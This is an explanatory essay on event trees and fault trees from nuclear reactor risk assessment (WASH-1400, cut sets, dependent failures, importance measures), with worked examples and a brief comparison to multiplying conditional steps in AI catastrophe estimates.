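# Event Trees and Fault Trees from Nuclear Risk Assessment as Precedents for AI Risk Chains

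## Why reactor accidents were broken into sequences

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often accidents will happen, and how bad they will be, by modelling the failures that lead to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first to apply the method fully to nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team wanted to know how often a reactor's fuel would melt, but no commercial plant of the kind they studied had yet had such an accident. So they divided the accident into sequences of smaller failures, estimated how likely each failure was, and multiplied the estimates together. Many estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have the same form.

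### Cooling a reactor that is switched off

A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In the American plants of the 1970s, the reactor core held about 100 tons of uranium in metal fuel rods, each half an inch across and twelve feet long, inside a large steel vessel full of water. Operators or automatic circuits can stop the fission quickly by driving control rods into the core, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. Right after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7% of the reactor's earlier power. For a plant that produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, a typical size at the time, that is more than 200 megawatts. Decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, so the core still needs cooling after shutdown.

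If cooling fails, the water boils off and the fuel heats toward its melting point, around 5,000°F (about 2,800°C), where it begins a meltdown, or core melt. A meltdown matters so much because the core contains by far the largest share of the plant's radioactivity, and the fuel retains about 98% of the radioactivity it generates as long as it stays cool enough.

Rasmussen's team distinguished two ways a core could melt. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel in the cooling system breaks, and the very high-pressure water flashes to steam and blows out through the hole. In a transient, a disturbance such as a power cut requires the reactor to shut down, and then either the shutdown fails or the systems that remove decay heat fail. Plants have two main defences. The emergency core cooling system has its own pumps, pipes and water supplies, and delivers water to the core when the normal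 coolant is gone. The containment is a nearly leak-tight building around the reactor that holds in whatever escapes, though it mostly delays the release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected a molten core to take half a day to a day to melt through the thick concrete floor, by which point much of the airborne radioactivity would have decayed or settled on the walls.

A disaster for the public requires several failures in a row: something disturbs the reactor, shutdown or cooling fails, the fuel melts, and the containment fails early enough to matter. Engineers called this layering of protections defence in depth, and for years they relied on it without estimating the overall risk.

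### Nothing to count

Insurers can estimate the risk of common accidents from past records, without a model. Motor vehicles killed 55,791 Americans in 1969, for example, and the rate changes little from year to year. Meltdowns had no such record. Rasmussen's team found none in some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Three years later, in the official review of the study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and some 2,000 from the Navy, whose relevance they doubted. They pointed out that a record without meltdowns gives at best an upper bound on the probability of one.

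The bound is loose. If meltdowns occur at random at a constant rate r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−rT). For T = 300, that chance is about 5% at a rate of one in 100, so a clean record is strong evidence against higher rates. But the chance is 74% at one in 1,000 and 99.97% at one in a million, so the record is only weak evidence for choosing between these two rates. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, which planners then expected by 2000, the first rate means an average of one meltdown a year and the second means one every thousand years. That fleet would have to run for about 3,000 years without a meltdown to lower the bound to one in a million by experience alone.

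### Consequences without probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, had faced this gap almost from the start. In 1950 its safety advisers were worried about the reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for weapons. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Wellock (2021), recounts their remark that proof that the chance of disaster was only one in a million would settle their concerns.

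In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric, the company that ran Hanford, proposed a way to get such a number. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, the director's memo treated a disaster as the end of a "chain of events", a run of small malfunctions and mistakes that analysts could examine one at a time and then combine. The 1975 study had the same central idea. General Electric found within eight months that it could not make the idea work. Its staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, their data did not suit the statistics, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew the other's field.

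The first substantial public report on civilian reactor accidents estimated their consequences but included hardly any probabilities. In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory responded with the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, or WASH-740. It assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and the worst accident its analysts could construct, in which the coolant escapes and both the emergency cooling and the containment fail. WASH-740 estimated that such an accident would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. For the likelihood, the laboratory polled experts and got a figure of about one in a million per reactor per year. Bartel reports that some of the experts refused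 to give a figure because doing so would support the idea that one was possible. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

Readers remembered the deaths. Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument critics made.

An update of the report in 1964 and 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown and larger reactors contain more radioactive material. The AEC also tried to estimate the probability of a major accident. One estimate, based on the limited operating record, could only set an upper limit of one major accident per 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year for 1,000 reactors. Another, which combined judgement with failure data, gave between one in 10^8 and one in 10^16 per year. (Wellock credits the first estimate to a contractor,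 Planning Research Corporation; Bartel credits the contractor with the second.) The two results differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC did not publish the update.

In 1966 reviewers of two new, larger plants recognised that a molten core might breach the containment. Engineers nicknamed this the China syndrome, after a joke about where the molten mass would end up. Until then officials could say that even the worst accident would stay inside the building. Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that from then on officials had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors still counted as safe.

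That argument depends on a believable probability, and the manufacturers were not supplying one. General Electric put the odds of a routine disturbance followed by a failed emergency shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the figure "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the odds at between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

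### A study to bury WASH-740

The push for a new study came from politics as much as engineering. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised an entirely new revision. It planned to use a few staff members and about $200,000, but the staff were busy with licence applications and made no progress. Meanwhile a federal appeals court ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify leaving the worst accidents out of those reviews. Saul Levine, an AEC staff member on loan to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, recommended that the committee request a study of both the probabilities and the consequences of major accidents.

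The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the study. In March 1972 Hanauer met Rasmussen, who proposed using fault trees, diagrams that trace the failure of a system back to failures of its parts. Bell Labs had devised them a decade earlier for the US ballistic missile program. Faster computers and more operating data would help. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. Hanauer also had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study went ahead anyway, with Rasmussen as part-time director and Levine running it day to day.

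The study's charter of 4 August 1972 was modest. It called for meaningful conclusions about accident risks using current technology, noted that the results would be imprecise in places, and described the work as a first step in developing the method. The team later added its own aims, including a realistic estimate rather than a deliberately pessimistic one and an independent check on the safety practices of industry and government.

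The AEC's leaders hoped for a favourable report. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought it would "bury WASH-740". The chairman, James Schlesinger, expected it to show that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered the 1965 numbers, resisted any work on consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. He gave way in May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Wellock says the figure rested more on judgement than method, since the team had done little fault-tree work by then.

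The study's sponsors had a favourite answer, which is a good reason to distrust a study, and some of their influence survived. The comparisons with plane crashes and other hazards in the executive summary grew out of a section that Ramey had added. But the final estimate of about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was not what the sponsors expected, and it was some fifty times higher than the customary one in a million. The study took about 60 people three years and some $4 million, and it relied on close analysis of two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Congress had dissolved the AEC by the time the final version appeared in October 1975, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it. Three years later, Lewis and colleagues endorsed the method but found that the study had understated its uncertainty.

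### Multiplying the steps

The calculation rests on a few definitions. A frequency is a count per unit of time, and it can be any positive number: Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. For rare events the two nearly coincide, so that an event with a frequency of 0.01 per year has a probability of about 0.00995 of happening at least once in a given year. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A). The product rule connects them:

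P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The rule also works when the first factor is a frequency, such as how often A happens, and the second is the chance that B then follows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrated this with road deaths. Of the 15 million accidents in 1971, about one in 300 killed someone, and 15,000,000 × 1/300 gives 50,000 deaths a year. The 1/300 is a conditional probability, the chance of a death given a crash, so the chance of a death on an ordinary drive would be the wrong number to use. Longer chains work the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it.

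The rule is attractive because it gives probabilities for events nobody has seen. The chance of fifty heads in fifty flips of a fair coin is about one in 10^15. Nobody has observed such a run, but the figure isn't in doubt because the chance of each flip is known. The study illustrated the same point with poker, where the chance of four of a kind in two successive hands is about one in ten million. Dixy Lee Ray, then the AEC's chairman, used that comparison before Congress in 1974 to convey how unlikely a major reactor accident was.

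The systems in a reactor depend on one another, unlike coin tosses or hands dealt from a reshuffled deck. If the electricity supply to the safety systems fails, the emergency cooling fails with it, however reliable its pumps are in normal conditions. Multiplying the everyday failure rates of the two therefore gives far too low a probability that both fail. Rasmussen's team noted that earlier reliability estimates had generally put failure rates well below those seen in practice, and they spent much of their effort on such dependences for that reason.

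The catastrophe that people fear from advanced AI has not happened either, so it has no observed frequency, and many who estimate its probability multiply a series of conditional steps as Rasmussen did. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a draft on the possibility of very rapid AI progress, cited his study as a success of foresight because it had correctly predicted details of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant that earlier experts had missed. A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, examines the case and suggests that it has little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI. That may well be right about foresight, but a product of conditional steps can go wrong in the same ways whether the steps describe pumps or AI systems, and nuclear engineers have had half a century to learn what those ways are.

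## Event trees: from a first failure to the possible outcomes

Rasmussen's team used event trees to list the chains of failures along which they would multiply probabilities. An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event, the first failure or disturbance from which an accident could develop, and branches at each safeguard that may work or fail. Each path from the initiating event to an outcome is an accident sequence. The team adapted the diagram from the decision trees that business analysts used to compare choices with uncertain results. They changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions.

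A diagram of everything that could happen in a reactor would be unmanageable. Lewis and colleagues estimated that such a diagram would have perhaps billions of paths, and described every method of analysis as a way of selecting a piece small enough to study. An event tree covers the paths that lead forward from one event, while a fault tree covers those that lead back from one.

Event trees also made engineers consider the total failure of a safety system. Under conventional practice, they gave each system enough backup to meet a design standard and then ignored the possibility that it would fail completely. Rasmussen's team assumed that any system could fail and assigned each failure a probability.

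### A broken pipe

The team's main example was a break in a large pipe of the system that cools the core. An appendix to the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), contains a step-by-step analysis of this example. "Large" meant anything from a hole about six inches across to a complete break of the largest pipe. Smaller breaks had their own trees because they call for different equipment. The location of the break also matters, but data on pipe failures were too imprecise to estimate a separate probability for each location, so the team assumed that the pipe broke wherever that would put the most strain on the emergency cooling.

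After a break, the plant's safety systems have five functions, whatever the details of the design:

1. Shut down the reactor.
2. Cool the core.
3. Remove radioactivity from the air inside the containment.
4. Remove decay heat from the containment, so that steam pressure does not burst it.
5. Keep the containment intact.

The team wrote these functions across the top of the page, after the pipe break, in roughly chronological order. Under each one they drew an upper branch for success and a lower branch for failure. Five two-way splits give 2^5 = 32 sequences. In the first sequence, every function succeeds. Regulators already required plants to withstand that accident.

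The order of the functions affects how easy the tree is to simplify. A function whose failure disables others belongs near the start, so that the branches to its right reflect its effects. For example, shutdown comes before cooling because a core still undergoing fission can overheat even with emergency water flowing through it.

### Removing impossible branches

Most of the 32 paths are combinations that make no physical sense or don't change the outcome. The team identified them by working out how each failure would affect the other functions.

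The team first removed the shutdown function from its tree, leaving 16 paths. The tree applies to a pressurised-water reactor such as Surry, which keeps the water around the core at too high a pressure to boil. When a large pipe breaks in such a plant, the water escapes so fast that fission adds little heat, and the emergency water contains boron, which prevents fission from restarting, so the core stays shut down even if the control rods fail.

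The team then doubled the tree again by splitting emergency cooling into two phases. During injection, the emergency system refills the reactor with stored water. About half an hour later the store runs low, and operators switch the pumps to recirculation, which reuses the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. With both phases on the tree there are 32 paths again, and the links between functions cut them to 12:

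- If injection fails, the core melts, and recirculation can no longer prevent it. The molten core will also breach the containment sooner or later, so that function has only one possible outcome. Of the 16 paths that begin with failed injection, four remain.
- If injection works but heat removal fails, pressure builds until the containment bursts. The cooling water also becomes so hot that the recirculation pumps stop working. Neither recirculation nor containment needs a branch here.
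- If injection and heat removal work but recirculation fails, the core melts and the containment fails. Together with the previous cut, this leaves eight of the 16 paths that begin with successful injection.

The team kept some branches that do not affect whether the core melts. For example, after injection fails, the tree still splits on heat removal, because heat removal affects how and when the containment fails, and therefore how much radioactivity escapes.

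The team then added electric power directly after the pipe break, because injection, recirculation, heat removal and the removal of radioactivity all need it. If power fails, no other branch follows, so the tree gains only a thirteenth path. The main report has a simplified tree with power in the same position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained there that after a break without power, the core would melt, only natural settling would remove radioactivity from the air, and rising pressure could break the containment.

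The tree the team used for Surry lists specific equipment in place of the general functions and has 38 numbered sequences, the last of which is the loss of power. One heading covers the possibility that the emergency cooling equipment works as designed but the core melts anyway, perhaps because the break has distorted the fuel too much for water to cool it. The heading for the containment sprays is early in the tree because the team suspected that the sprays might affect emergency cooling. Later analysis found no important effect, but the team did not move the heading.

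Pruning reduced the possible sequences after a large pipe break in a pressurised-water reactor from roughly 4,000 to about 150, counting the ways the containment might fail. But each cut depends on a judgement about physics, and a wrong judgement can remove a real accident from the total without leaving any sign in the final number. Many of the team's cuts were cautious because they assumed that a melted core always ends up outside the containment. Lewis and colleagues still considered a deep understanding of the plant's engineering essential to the method.

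### Grouping the outcomes by release

How much a meltdown harms the public depends largely on how the containment fails. The team drew a second, smaller tree of containment failures and attached it to the sequences that end in a melted core. For pressurised-water reactors, it covers a steam explosion in the reactor vessel, leakage, burning hydrogen, excess pressure and melting through the floor. Which of these are plausible depends on the earlier sequence. If heat removal has worked, the chance that pressure bursts the containment is negligible, with or without burning hydrogen, so the tree omits the hydrogen and excess-pressure branches. If heat removal has failed, a burst from pressure becomes likely.

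The trees for this type of reactor contained about 1,000 core-melt sequences in total. Most involved similar physical processes, so the team sorted them into a few dozen cases, calculated the radioactive release for each with a computer model, and grouped the results into nine release categories. One of the largest releases involves a steam explosion that throws debris through the containment dome after the systems for removing radioactivity have failed. In a smaller release, some of those systems have worked.

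The team added the frequencies of the sequences in each category to get the frequency of a release of that size. They could leave out a sequence if it was much rarer than others in the same category. Leaving out a handful of rare sequences is safe, but thousands of them could add significantly to the total.

### The frequency of one sequence

The frequency of a sequence comes from the product rule. If I is the initiating event and B1 to Bn are the branches along one path, then:

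f(sequence) = f(I) × P(B1 | I) × P(B2 | I, B1) × … × P(Bn | I, B1, …, Bn−1)

Here f(I) might be the number of large pipe breaks per reactor-year. The team calculated most of the failure probabilities with fault trees. For success branches they often approximated the probability as 1, because failure probabilities were generally below 0.1.

The probability that a function fails can differ between paths in the same tree because it depends on what happened earlier on each path. In the pressurised-water reactor, a single control system automatically starts both the removal of radioactivity and the removal of heat. If radioactivity removal succeeded, the control system must have worked, so the probability that heat removal fails should not include a failure of that system. If radioactivity removal failed, a broken control system may be the reason, so heat removal is more likely to fail as well.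 A single average probability would therefore be too high on the first path and too low on the second.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions can matter. Suppose that a leak occurs with a frequency of 0.001 per year. Electric power then fails with probability 0.01, and cooling fails with probability 0.01 when power is available. Cooling cannot work without power. The tree has three paths:

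| After the leak | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.00098 | Core safe |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.0000099 | Core damage |
| Power fails, so cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

Core damage occurs on two paths, with a total frequency of about 0.00002 per year, or once in 50,000 years.

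Treating power and cooling as two independent barriers would give 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year, or once in ten million years, which is about 200 times too low. Cooling is certain to fail once power has failed, so the last factor should be 1 instead of 0.01, which makes the answer 100 times larger. The calculation also omits the path on which power works and cooling fails on its own, and adding that path roughly doubles the answer again.

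The mistake would also mislead anyone trying to make the plant safer. If engineers made the power supply ten times more reliable, the independent-barriers calculation would predict a tenfold drop in the frequency of core damage. The real frequency would fall only to about 0.000011 per year, a little over half its earlier value, because the cooling system's own failures would remain. The pumps' dependence on electricity is easy to spot, but less obvious shared causes, such as the same maintenance error on several pumps, need separate treatment.

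Rasmussen's team estimated the harm from releases by multiplying the unconditional probabilities of a release, of each kind of weather, and of the wind carrying the radioactivity towards a given population. They first checked whether these factors might be linked. The most plausible link was that violent weather might cause an accident, but such weather would also dilute the radioactivity quickly, so the team judged the effect on total risk negligible.

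### What yes-or-no branches represent badly

The trees treat a safeguard as either working or failing, but real equipment can do something in between. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of a valve, which may be open or closed but sometimes just leaks. They concluded that two-way branches could model such cases only imperfectly.

Rasmussen's team usually counted partial success as failure. Surry had four sets of recirculating spray pumps to help remove heat from the containment, and the team required two for success during the first day. One set would still have removed a good deal of heat, but the team counted that case as a complete loss of heat removal. If the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing rose above the regulatory limit, the team assumed that the whole core melted. These choices overstate the risk, which the team accepted because nobody could yet reliably calculate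 how well a partly working cooling system would perform.

It is harder to tell which branch is worse when the containment leaks, because a larger leak releases more radioactivity at first but can prevent a much bigger release later. A hole about four inches across lets out enough gas to keep the containment from bursting under pressure and the hydrogen from burning. The team used roughly that size as the dividing line for pressurised-water reactors, so a three-inch hole did not count as a containment failure.

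Fires are harder still to fit into a tree. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that no one would model a fire with only two branches, one where it starts and one where it does not. Fires vary in how serious they are and how early people put them out. They called the two-way structure a "straitjacket" for this kind of problem and noted that work on extending it was under way. One remedy is to divide a continuous quantity into classes, as Rasmussen's team did with the size of pipe breaks. A tree could have separate branches for small, medium and large fires, and for quick and slow responses. But each division multiplies the number of paths, and each new branch needs its own probability, which is hard to estimate when there have been few fires of that kind.

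Timing is a problem even when equipment either works perfectly or fails completely. The first containment sprays at Surry use stored water that runs out within about an hour. If the core melts after that, removing radioactivity from the air depends on the recirculating sprays, and without them it fails when it is most needed. A path that records only which systems worked would not show this. Some sequences in the Surry tree also have two versions that differ only in the order of the failures. In one, the loss of heat removal disables recirculation, and in the other, recirculation fails first. The team added written descriptions and tables of event times to the trees to keep track of such differences.

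Sometimes the team did not know the timing at all. In a boiling-water reactor such as Peach Bottom, the emergency water contains no boron, so fission can restart if the control rods have failed. The heat would blow the water out of the core and stop the fission, until the water fell back and the cycle repeated. This "chugging" might give operators enough time to shut the reactor down by hand, but the team could not estimate how long the core would survive it, so they assumed that a failed shutdown after a pipe break always led to a meltdown.

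## Fault trees: how likely one safety system is to fail

Every branch of an event tree needs a probability that some safeguard will fail. For many safety systems, Rasmussen's team had no record of a complete failure, but they did have data on pumps, valves and pipes, and some on the mistakes of operators and maintenance crews. A fault tree uses such data to estimate the probability that the whole system will fail. It is a diagram that starts from one system failure and works back, through AND and OR gates, to the smaller failures that could cause it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the method could therefore give a probability even where nobody had data on the failure of the whole system.

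### From missiles to reactors

The US Air Force had the same problem with its Minuteman nuclear missiles, because there was no record of accidental launches either. Ericson (1999) credits the fault tree to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it around 1961 to evaluate the Minuteman launch control system. Bell Labs reported the results in September 1962. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprinted the method for a later version of the missile and set rules for seven contractors, including Boeing, to draw fault trees of their own equipment.

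Bell's engineers introduced the idea with a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to open (A) while the heat stays on. The heat stays on if the temperature sensor fails (B), the controller fails (C) or the gas valve sticks open (D). With a plus sign for OR and multiplication for AND, the burst F is:

F = A × (B + C + D)

The missile's trees were far larger, but their shape could be informative before anyone added numbers. One safeguard was a switch that had to be armed before a launch. Its designers made it fail in the armed position so that it would not make the missiles more vulnerable to enemy action. Many single faults could therefore arm it, so its tree consists mostly of OR gates.

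Boeing later used the method for aircraft. Its paper *Fault Tree for Safety* gives the example of a loss of steering during take-off. The analysts looked for the most likely paths to the failure, such as loose parts blocking the rudder pedals, and then tried out design changes on paper. These changes lowered the estimated failure rate from about 12 to about 4 per 100 million flight hours.

Using a fault tree to compare two versions of a design is less risky than relying on the absolute probability it gives, because errors in the data affect both versions and partly cancel. Wellock writes that early users kept to such comparisons because they had little data and knew they might have missed some mishaps. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation of the absolute chance of mission success gave an unacceptably low figure, and the agency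 responded by relying on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The Reactor Safety Study needed the absolute numbers, and Boeing analysts worked on its fault trees. David Haasl, who had recognised the method's value at Boeing in 1963, later helped teach fault tree analysis to more than 200 Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff and contractors. That course became the Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which NASA describes as the leading technical source on the subject.

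### Gates and cut sets

The failure at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. Its definition has to match the failure on the event-tree branch whose probability the fault tree is used to calculate. For example, Surry needed two of its four sets of recirculating spray pumps, so the top event for those pumps is the loss of at least three sets.

The bottom of the tree consists of basic events, such as a pump failing to start, which analysts do not break down further. Boeing told its contractors to stop at the level where they could readily support a failure probability with evidence.

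Gates connect the levels. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate passes it upward if any of them does. In Boeing's aircraft guide, an event goes under an OR gate if it would cause the event above it by itself. Otherwise, the analyst works out which combination of events is necessary and sufficient, and puts that combination under an AND gate. Under the missile plan, if a fault could spread only through parts that were working normally, the analyst assumed that they were working, even though a second failure might have stopped the fault.

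For independent events, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the overlap, so that for two inputs:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

A cut set is any combination of basic failures that causes the top event. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave too few to cause the top event. The water heater has three minimal cut sets, each combining a failure of the relief valve with a failure of the sensor, the controller or the gas valve. Surry's spray pumps have four, one for each way of choosing three of the four pump sets, if each pump set counts as a single part. The top event occurs when, and only when, at least one minimal cut set occurs, so the list of minimal cut sets contains everything the tree implies about how the system can fail.

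### Two pumps and one tank

Suppose a cooling system has two trains, meaning separate lines of equipment that can each do the whole job. Each train has a pump, which fails when needed with probability 0.03, and a valve, which fails with probability 0.02. Both trains draw water from the same tank through a shared valve, which fails with probability 0.0075. The failures are independent, and the numbers are illustrative.

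The top event is that no water reaches the core. An AND gate below it joins the failure of train 1 to the failure of train 2. Each train has an OR gate with three inputs: the tank valve (T), the train's own pump (P1 or P2) and the train's own valve (V1 or V2). The tree is therefore:

(T + P1 + V1) × (T + P2 + V2)

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine combinations, but these letters stand for events, not numbers, and they follow the rules of Boolean algebra. T × T is simply T, because it is the same valve failing once. T × P2 is redundant, because T is enough without P2, and so are the three other combinations of T with a second part. Five minimal cut sets remain:

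| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tank valve | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Both pumps | 0.03 × 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Pump 1 and valve 2 | 0.03 × 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Valve 1 and pump 2 | 0.02 × 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Both train valves | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Sum | | 0.0100 |

Adding the cut sets' probabilities without subtracting their overlaps is called the rare-event approximation. This system is simple enough to calculate exactly. The chance that a train's own pump or valve fails is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.0494, so the chance that both trains fail in this way is 0.0494² ≈ 0.00244. Including the tank valve gives a system failure probability of 1 − 0.9925 × 0.99756 ≈ 0.0099. The approximation double-counts the few occasions when two cut sets occur together, which makes it less than 1% too high.

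The tank valve accounts for three quarters of the system's failure probability, although it is the most reliable part in the system. Adding a complete third train would reduce the failure probability only from about 0.0100 to 0.0076, and making both pumps ten times more reliable would reduce it only to about 0.0080.

An analyst could easily skip the Boolean step and work up the tree gate by gate, which would give each train a failure probability of about 0.0075 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.0575. Multiplying the two trains' probabilities would give 0.0033, a third of the right answer, because the calculation would treat the tank valve as two separate valves that both had to fail.

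Boeing proved a general rule for branches that share a failure. Combining their probabilities directly gives a result that is correct or too high if they meet at an OR gate, and too low if they meet at an AND gate. Boeing also offered a cautious shortcut of setting the shared part's failure probability to 1 everywhere it appears except once. For the pumps, this gives 0.0575, which is safe but nearly six times too high.

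A shared fault can matter even when it is much less likely than the other faults. Suppose the top event occurs only if two branches both fail, and each branch can fail through its own fault, with probability 0.01, or through a shared fault, with probability 0.001. Leaving the shared fault out of one branch lowers that branch's failure probability only from 0.011 to 0.010. But the true probability of the top event is about 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011, while the simplified tree gives 0.010 × 0.011 = 0.00011, which is ten times too low.

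Analysts cannot do this reduction by hand for a real system. Boeing estimated that a tree with 100 gates typically has thousands of failure paths and one with 200 gates has millions. Its engineers used a computer to generate random failures and see which combinations caused the top event. Estimating a probability of 0.00001 this way for a tree of 300 gates would have taken about 275 hours. They cut the time to 17 minutes by making failures artificially common and then correcting the result.

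### When adding the cut sets fails

The rare-event approximation requires small probabilities. Boyer (2017) sets the limit at 0.1 in the NASA training slides *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.

Suppose a top event has three independent routes, each with probability 0.3. Their sum is 0.9, but the chance that none occurs is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the top event's true probability is 0.657. The sum is too high because it double-counts cases where two routes occur and triple-counts cases where all three do. A fourth such route would raise the sum to 1.2, which cannot be a probability. With three routes at 0.1 each, the sum is 0.3 and the true value is 0.271. At 0.01 each, the difference is negligible.

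The figure of 0.657 also depends on the three routes being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of at least one occurring would be 0.3, and if no two could occur together, it would be 0.9. Small probabilities make the overlap negligible only if the routes are independent or nearly so. If three routes at 0.01 each always occurred together, the probability would be 0.01 and the sum, 0.03, would be three times too high, just as it is for routes at 0.3 each. The sum is never too low, whatever the overlap.

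When failure probabilities are large, analysts also can't treat the success branches of an event tree as certain, as they usually do, because a safeguard that fails 30% of the time works only 70% of the time.

### Which part matters most

Two importance measures rank the parts of a system by their effect on its failure probability. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a part is the share of the system's failure probability that comes from cut sets containing that part. Risk achievement worth is the system's failure probability if the part is certain to fail, divided by the system's ordinary failure probability.

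For the tank valve, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.0075 / 0.0100 = 0.75. A perfect tank valve would cut the system's failure probability by three quarters, to 0.0025. The valve's risk achievement worth is 1 / 0.0100 = 100, because the system is certain to fail if the valve fails.

Each pump is in two cut sets, with a combined probability of 0.0015, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.15. If one pump is certain to fail, the system depends on the tank valve and the other train, and its failure probability rises to about 0.0075 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.0575, so the pump's risk achievement worth is 5.75.

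| Part | Failure probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank valve | 0.0075 | 0.75 | 100 |
| Each pump | 0.03 | 0.15 | 5.75 |
| Each train valve | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.75 |

The Fussell-Vesely values for all five parts add up to 1.25 because a cut set with two parts counts towards both, so they can't be read as each part's separate share of the system's failure probability.

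The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that the tank itself could rupture, with a probability of 0.00001. That would raise the total by about a thousandth, so the tank's Fussell-Vesely importance would be about 0.001, and a stronger tank would barely reduce the risk. Its risk achievement worth would still be about 100, so letting the tank deteriorate could make the system far more likely to fail. Analysts can use Fussell-Vesely importance to find improvements and risk achievement worth to decide what to protect.

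### Failures that stay hidden

The probability of a cut set also depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. A part that fails at a constant rate λ has a probability 1 − e^(−λt) of failing within time t, which is about λt when λt is small. Bell's engineers considered two such parts, A and B, that cause an accident only if both are broken at the same time.

If parts A and B fail at rates λA and λB and nobody checks either during a period T, the chance that both fail is about λA × λB × T². If an alarm reveals any failure of A and a crew repairs it at once, but B remains unchecked, both parts can be down together only if B fails first, so the chance is half as large. Periodic tests of A lower the chance by less. If the crew divides the period into n equal intervals and tests A at the end of each, the chance is (n + 1) / (2n) of its unchecked value. One test halfway through lowers it by 25%,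 and nine evenly spaced tests lower it by 45%.

The engineers also found, to their surprise, that it makes no difference whether the crew tests the more reliable part or the less reliable one.

An ordinary AND gate does not account for the order of failures. Boeing later added a gate for cases in which order matters, such as an automatic switch that transfers an aircraft to emergency power. The aircraft loses power if the switch breaks before the main supply fails, but not if it breaks after the transfer.

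Bell's engineers were cautious about these calculations. Their component model left out early defects and wear, and some of their combinations were only approximately valid. They warned of a tendency to put "implicit faith" in calculated numbers and forget their "shaky foundations". They still thought the figures were useful for finding the critical parts of a system.

### Joining fault trees to event trees

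Two safeguards on the same event-tree path may depend on the same equipment, so analysts have to link the event tree to its fault trees. They treat the accident sequence as a top event, with an AND gate joining the initiating event to the fault trees of all the safeguards that fail along the path. They then reduce the combined tree to minimal cut sets, as with the two pump trains.

Suppose that the plant with the two pumps also has containment sprays, which draw on the same tank through the same valve. The sprays have a further probability of 0.0025 of failing on their own. Cooling and sprays then each fail with a probability of about 0.01, and multiplying the two gives 0.0001 for the loss of both. If C stands for all the cooling failures that do not involve the tank valve, and S for the sprays' own failures, the linked calculation is:

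(T + C) × (T + S) = T + C × S

0.0075 + 0.0025 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0075

The tank valve is in both fault trees, but its full failure probability counts only once toward the chance of losing both safeguards. That chance is 75 times higher than the product of the two safeguards' separate failure probabilities.

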